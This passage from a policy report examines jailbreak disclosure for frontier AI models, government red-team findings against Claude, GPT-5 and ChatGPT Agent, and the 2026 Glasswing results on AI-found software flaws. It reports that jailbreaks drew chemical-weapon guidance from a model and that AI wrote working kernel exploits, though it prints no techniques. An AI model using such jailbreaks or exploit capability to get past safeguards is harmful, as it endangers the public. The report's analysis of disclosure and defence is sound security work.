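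The two institutes tested several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic changed the design of its safeguards as a result. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that carries out tasks for users. OpenAI changed the product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its classifiers.

CAISI also found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, under some conditions, could let an attacker take over a session and impersonate the user. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. The attack relied partly on ordinary software flaws, which may explain why OpenAI could fix them so quickly. Repairing a classifier can take longer. Anthropic needed about two weeks to do so in June, while the US government waited.

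These cases are better evidence that sharing leads to repairs than anything the Forum has published, because they link specific findings to specific changes. But the companies chose what to make public, and they had invited the testers.

### What the law requires

In the requests described earlier, the financial authorities do not ask banks to share jailbreaks. In the ECB's July letter, Buch listed software vulnerabilities and threat intelligence among the things banks might exchange, but did not mention jailbreaks. A bank could stretch "vulnerabilities" to cover them, though the letter is about protecting banks' own systems from attack.

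The duties that AI laws place on developers mostly begin after something has gone wrong. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include incidents that lead to a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

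A jailbreak that has harmed nobody does not meet that definition. The AI Office could still learn of it, because developers that sign the code commit to updating their safety report on a model if they have reason to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds. The code also suggests bug bounties and reporting channels as ways to monitor a model after release, but it does not require developers to share jailbreaks with competitors.

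California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, works in a similar way. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophe the model helped cause, and a loss of control over the model that injures someone. The list does not include finding a jailbreak in a test. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, so a bank could report one but does not have to.

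New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which wrote to banks about frontier AI in May. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. State governments would then share the information with each other, but not with banks or other developers.

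In June, Anthropic promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks. This promise gives officials their most direct claim to knowledge of jailbreaks, but it does not bind any other company.

### What a bank should do with a jailbreak

No rule described here specifically covers what a bank should do if its staff find a jailbreak in a supplier's model. Under the general rules, the bank remains responsible for services it outsources, so it should tell the supplier and find out whether its own systems are at risk. An EU bank has to tell its supervisor only if the jailbreak has caused a major computer incident.

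A bank often gets its AI from a software company that built its product on another developer's model. If the bank finds a jailbreak, it should tell both companies, because the software company can restrict the product while the developer works on the model. If the jailbreak might also work on other models, the bank should report it separately to their developers. An earlier Anthropic disclosure policy said that researchers were free to report similar flaws to other companies.

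Other banks can receive a less detailed report later. If a jailbreak made a bank's customer chatbot reveal account information, the bank could tell an information-sharing group such as FS-ISAC which product was affected and which setting stopped the jailbreak. The group's members could then check their own chatbots without receiving the jailbreak itself.

### The case that reporting channels are inadequate

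In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that these routes do not work well. They say that many developers offer no official way to report a jailbreak, that most existing programmes impose broad NDAs, and that developers grade the severity of reports by rules outsiders cannot see.

The two authors found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google thought that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it preferred users to report them inside the product. When the authors tried this, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not explain the jailbreak that produced it. They also dispute Google's premise, because developers can sometimes block a whole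 class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

SpaceXAI told researchers to use an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to that address, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Some developers may deliberately leave reports of jailbreaks unanswered. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid keeping records of its models' risks, because the records could later help someone sue it for negligence. A developer that acknowledges a jailbreak and is slow to fix it may be worse off in court than one that never replied to the report.

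A leaderboard that Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, published a few days before the essay supports part of this case. The researchers estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably get help from each model with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The large differences in cost between models show that some developers lag well behind safeguards that others already use. The study also shows that outsiders can find many jailbreaks cheaply, so a developer without a reporting channel probably misses some. However, the study did not test reporting channels, and good results for two models do not prove they are secure, since the essay mentions a universal jailbreak of one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol.

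The evidence about the channels comes mainly from the authors' experience and the programmes' published terms. Gleave leads an organisation that tests models, so he stands to gain if developers take outside testing more seriously. But anyone can check the point about NDAs, because Anthropic's published rules forbid participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without consent.

Some of that secrecy is justified. A method for getting biological weapons advice might still work on another developer's model after Anthropic has blocked it on its own, so Anthropic's fix doesn't make the method safe to publish. It is much harder to justify stopping a researcher from telling the other developer, or from saying years later that a serious jailbreak existed and how long it took to fix. The paper accepts that NDAs should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but calls for exceptions for governments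 and affected competitors, and for permission to describe the work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period.

In the long run they want an independent body to receive jailbreaks, grade them, notify all affected developers at once and publish statistics. They model it on the coordination centre that has done similar work for software since 1988. In July researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to that centre. A researcher would need to report only once, and no single developer could suppress the finding. But the body would hold working jailbreaks for many models, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

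### When a report can lead to a suspension

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended in June after a report by Amazon's researchers. Anyone who finds a jailbreak now has to consider that the US government might suspend the model, and this changes finders' incentives in different ways.

Suppose a finder gains *F* when the developer fixes the jailbreak, and gains or loses *S* if the government suspends the model, which happens with probability *p*. Reporting is worthwhile if

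*F* + *pS* > 0

A bank that uses the model every day to find flaws might gain 1 from the fix and lose 20 from a suspension. With these invented figures, it would report a jailbreak only if the chance of a suspension were below 5%. A competitor that stood to win customers might gain 20 from the suspension. It would report the jailbreak whatever the chance of a suspension, would have reason to exaggerate, and might tell the government before telling the developer.

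Independent researchers have less at stake in the suspension. They may lose access to the model for a while, but they care more about credit, payment and legal safety. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that looking for harmful answers breaks developers' usage rules, and that promises not to sue may not cover jailbreaks. The June suspension may have helped these researchers, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe it pushed Anthropic to open its cyber programme, which has no NDA. Anthropic's biological programme kept its NDA.

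Amazon sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud, so it also lost business during the suspension and does not look like a rival trying to harm Anthropic. If Anthropic failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, as the administration claims, the episode was more a failure of Anthropic's own channel for handling reports than a competitor's misuse of one.

Many people who might find jailbreaks disliked the outcome. According to The Record, more than 100 cybersecurity professionals eventually signed the open letter that Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised against the export controls. Some of them may hesitate to report a minor jailbreak to an official who could treat it as an emergency.

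Anthropic, at least, has promised to pass significant jailbreaks on to the government, so reporting one privately to the company no longer keeps it from the government. The Forum warned in May about a similar situation, in which voluntary sharing sets off an official process. Banks and other partners will therefore probably report less than they would if suspension were impossible, while outsiders and competitors may report more. No public figures on reports before and after June are available to test this.

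An agreed severity scale could reduce the problem. If officials committed not to suspend a model over jailbreaks below a certain grade, *p* would be close to zero for minor jailbreaks, and a bank could report them without fear of losing the model. Banks would still have reason to hesitate over reporting serious jailbreaks, which are the most likely to lead to a suspension. They would lose less if the government asked the developer to block only the affected ability and let verified defenders keep their access.

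## What restricted access achieved in 2026

Restricting Mythos Preview was meant to let defenders use it to fix flaws before attackers had equal tools. By late 2026 it was clear that the model could find many real flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 of them in one version of Firefox. But most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch in November, and at least one group of attackers was by then using AI to turn new patches into attacks.

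### The open-source count

Anthropic published its first detailed results on 22 May, after using Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be confirmed as high or critical.

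Anthropic had also reported 530 flaws that it classed as high or critical to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. These figures count a different group of flaws from the 1,094. The 530 include some that no outside firm had confirmed, because some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for an outside check. For those, Anthropic relied on Claude's own severity rating. Another 827 confirmed flaws in the same severity range had yet to be reported. The two groups total 1,357, so they cannot all be among the 1,094.

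The apparent success rate depends heavily on which flaws are counted. Maintainers had patched 75, or 14%, of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Dividing those 75 patches by all 23,019 suspected flaws gives 0.3%, but that total includes flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported, which maintainers had little chance to patch.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were recent, so maintainers still had much of the usual 90 days left. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had to look for those patches itself and probably missed some. Maintainers were also already overloaded with security reports, and Anthropic sent them more.

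Later figures help test these reasons. The table covers flaws of every severity, and its May figures come from Anthropic and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
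| Reported without an outside check (included in the row above) | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

*Anthropic's counts for open-source software.*

With more time, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%. But by November, the 1,596 reports sent before 22 May were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from those reports, about 60% of those flaws would still have been open. The true share may be lower, because Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

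The overload seems to have got worse. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of reports by May but only 71% by November, and the number of reported flaws without a known patch almost tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

### What partners found in their own software

Glasswing's partners mostly search their own products, and their results are not included in the open-source count. Their reported total of more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in about a month is the programme's most impressive result and the hardest to check. Anthropic said that most partners had each found hundreds, and that several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. It withheld the details because publishing them would have put users at risk, and promised to release more once patches were widely installed. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 10,000 flaws were real or how many the partners have fixed.

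Cloudflare's figures also come only from the company. It reported finding 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

The 271 Firefox flaws that Mozilla attributes to Mythos are easier to check, because Firefox's code is public and anyone can look up the repairs. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla classed 180 of them as high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April, and outsiders still have to trust it about which of those Mythos found. Even so, this is the clearest success for restricted access, because Mozilla found the flaws and released the fixes while few people outside the programme could use the model.

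Microsoft, another launch partner, has publicly documented far more repairs. It averaged about 100 fixes a month in 2025. In 2026 it fixed nearly 1,000 flaws in its September release, more than 1,400 in October and nearly 1,100 in November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Microsoft credits the increase to bug hunting with AI models, as Hackaday reported in October, but that doesn't show how much of the work Mythos did. The release figures count finished patches, whereas the 10,000 flaws reported in May were only discoveries.

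Anthropic's May update included only one result from a bank, which it did not name, and that result involved fraud rather than patching. The bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

### Why repairs fell behind

A model can search many programs at once, but people have to reproduce each suspected flaw, judge its severity and write a report. The maintainer then has to design a fix that does not break anything else. By November outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports checked in this way had gone to maintainers. The gap is partly flaws that someone had already reported and partly work that Anthropic and the firms have not had the capacity to finish.

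Companies repairing their own code can patch flaws much faster than open-source projects can. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, its code-scanning product, customers used it with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. A bank with engineers and a public model may therefore repair more flaws than a bank with Mythos but no staff free to act on its findings.

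Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, but others wanted all the reports at once. On 8 October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. By then, it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them in bulk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The November count of 3,225 is lower because Anthropic has since removed duplicates and withdrawn some reports.

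Unchecked reports can create a lot of work for a software project, as they did for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and ended up with one flaw of low severity, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). In the autumn the project received 45 reports from OSS Scanner. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* lists five real vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports that did not describe a bug, and one that was completely wrong. Following the advice in that last report would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

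Part of the cost model by Pesoli and colleagues explains why the share of real flaws matters so much. If each report takes *h* hours to check and a share *π* of them are real, the checking time for each real flaw is

*h* / *π*

Maintainers' time limits how quickly users get a patch. If checking a report takes two hours and 94% of reports are real, as outside firms found for the flaws they reviewed, maintainers spend just over two hours checking reports for each real flaw. At curl's rate of 11%, they spend about 18 hours. The two percentages are not strictly comparable. The firms count a flaw as real even if the maintainer will not fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code, while curl's maintainers decide for themselves what counts as a vulnerability.

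Claude's severity ratings are an unreliable guide to what to check first. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws assessed by both it and the maintainers as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. A supplier that sorted its work by Claude's ratings would treat almost everything as urgent.

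A bank that sends a supplier or a rival everything its model has flagged mostly gives them the work of checking it. A few checked findings would help more. KIberblick, a German website that runs a bug-finding service, checks every finding and includes a demonstration before reporting it. By its own count, maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported. The service is tiny compared with Anthropic's programme, but its approach fits what curl's maintainers have been asking for.

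Sending too many reports can also undermine secrecy. Since 26 October, the curl project has required low- and medium-severity flaws to be reported publicly, citing an "avalanche" of reports. If a bank underestimates a flaw's severity and reports it publicly, attackers can read about it as soon as the maintainers can.

More money would pay for more people to do the checking. In March the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies to help maintainers deal with the reports, according to the Atlantic Council, a US policy institute. In mid-October OpenAI spent about $1.2 million, roughly a tenth of that total, searching for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with an unreleased model. The model found 2,300 suspected flaws and wrote 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control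 of the machine, Hackaday reports. That left the kernel's maintainers with hundreds of proven flaws to repair.

### The critics' case

The security researcher Bruce Schneier was among the first to question the results. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that there was "something fishy about the data". He called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

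Anthropic had good reason to withhold details of flaws that anyone could still exploit. But the hashes it publishes in their place do not prove that a flaw is real or serious, and Anthropic did not update its public ledger of findings for about three months after launching it in May. Schneier was right that outsiders had to take most of the claims on trust.

His claim about other models is harder to settle, and he gave no test results in his post to support it. Public models were finding serious flaws before Glasswing. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them high severity, and that Claude had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

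Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox, more than ten times as many, but the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the model. Pesoli and colleagues point out that Mozilla used the model within an elaborate system that generated test cases, ran many searches in parallel and removed duplicates. Anthropic's November figures for open-source software have a similar problem, because they include flaws found by all the Claude models the company used.

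There is stronger evidence that Mythos is better at writing exploits. In the patch tests by Xiao and colleagues, it wrote four times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. Anthropic says public models can find many flaws but miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. If so, a bank outside Glasswing could have found many of its own flaws with a public model, and being excluded hurt it less than it may have feared. Attackers could have found those flaws the same way, so restricting Mythos did less to stop them from finding flaws than to stop them from writing exploits quickly.

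VulnCheck compared Anthropic's claims with CVE records, the numbered entries in a public catalogue of known flaws. In April it found 40 records that credited Anthropic's researchers and only one that explicitly named Glasswing. By 9 November it had found 442 that it could attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published so far that year, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

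That share understates the programme's effect. Microsoft and Cisco need not credit Anthropic when they use Mythos to find flaws in their own products, and some maintainers release fixes without requesting a CVE record. Other flaws are still under embargo. But outsiders can confirm only as many flaws as the CVE records show, which is far fewer than 10,000.

VulnCheck also counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger in November, 15 more than in September, and concluded that repairs had almost stalled. Anthropic's own figure was 629. KIberblick found that the figures differ because VulnCheck counted ledger entries marked "fixed", while Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which it knows that a maintainer has released a patch. By that broader measure, fixes rose from 421 to 629 between VulnCheck's two reports, so repairs were slow but had not stopped. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck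 sells vulnerability data and advertises its products in the same post.

Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same flaw as another of its own findings. VulnCheck misunderstood the label and took the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. VulnCheck's work does contain better evidence of rediscovery. Of the findings Anthropic had revealed by September, 18 had been patched before Anthropic reported them. In another case, according to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have also seen several cases in which a researcher independently found a flaw that an AI tool had already identified. They now plan to release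 fixes more often instead of saving them up.

### The length of the head start

Mythos Preview had a lead when Glasswing began. The UK AI Security Institute reported that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. How long that lead lasted depends on whether it is measured against the public, rival developers or criminals.

After nine weeks, the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class. Its safeguards kept most of the hacking ability from ordinary customers, but Amazon's jailbreak showed that the head start depended partly on how well those safeguards worked.

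Defenders outside Glasswing had to wait longer for the restricted version. In August, Anthropic began letting Claude Security customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. They received detailed findings and suggested fixes but could not give the model other tasks, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Most outside defenders could not apply to use a Mythos model directly until October, six months after Glasswing began.

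OpenAI caught up faster than Anthropic had predicted rivals would. In June, Anthropic predicted that rivals would take 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating three months later, just under five months after Glasswing's launch. Anthropic's forecast was about many companies, though, and OpenAI also restricted Astra's most dangerous abilities. Still, by then anyone who could get around OpenAI's safeguards could have reached a similar tool. At about that time, Anthropic knew of only 421 open-source flaws that had been patched.

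Criminals do not have to wait for a general release. They can jailbreak a public model, remove the safeguards from one with public weights, or get into a restricted model through a vendor, as unauthorised users of Mythos Preview did in April. In November, Google's threat researchers and its security company Mandiant reported that attackers had begun to let AI agents carry out whole stages of real break-ins. At least one operation no longer needed a human to turn a new patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

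Defenders had therefore lost part of their advantage within about seven months, at least for flaws that already had a patch. Finding unknown flaws and combining them into a complete attack may still be harder without a restricted model. For a bank, that makes installing patches quickly more urgent than getting access to Mythos.

### Whether attackers used the flaws

VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 flaws and has evidence of attacks on only two of them. One is a critical flaw in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, that let outsiders read a site's database without logging in.

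Attackers ignore most flaws, whoever finds them. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, only about 200, or 0.2%, were on the US government's list of those known to be exploited. VulnCheck keeps its own list, which includes two of Anthropic's flaws, or 0.45%. VulnCheck takes this low number as a sign that Anthropic's flaws are not very useful to attackers. But the two percentages come from different lists, and two cases are far too few to show whether Anthropic's flaws are more or less dangerous than average.

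The wider figures do not yet show a surge in attacks. *VulnCheck's State of Exploitation Report with Patrick Garrity* (Bressers, 2026) reports that the number of catalogued flaws rose sharply in the first half of the year, but the number that attackers exploited did not grow from the year before. Restricted access may have helped by letting companies fix flaws first. Attackers may also have had enough older flaws and stolen passwords to work with, or victims may not have noticed the newer attacks. The figures cannot separate these explanations, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

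Users can remain exposed even when a defender finds a flaw first, as happened with a Linux flaw that Anthropic reported. The flaw is in the code that accepts internet connections, and Claude wrote an exploit that takes full control of some servers. The kernel's developers released a four-line fix in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, had not finished their own updates by 31 October. Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accept the kind of connection involved, and saw scans that seemed to be looking for the flaw. Hackaday had seen no mass attacks by 6 November. Administrators who could not yet patch were able to turn off the affected feature or block the unusual traffic that triggers the flaw.

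In another case, a suspected Chinese espionage group was exploiting a previously unknown flaw in VMware vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers, by early September. Broadcom, which makes vCenter, released a fix more than two months later. The company had had early access to Mythos Preview as a Glasswing partner since April, but it had not fixed the flaw when the attacks began. It is not publicly known whether Broadcom had searched vCenter with the model, or whether the model would have found the flaw.
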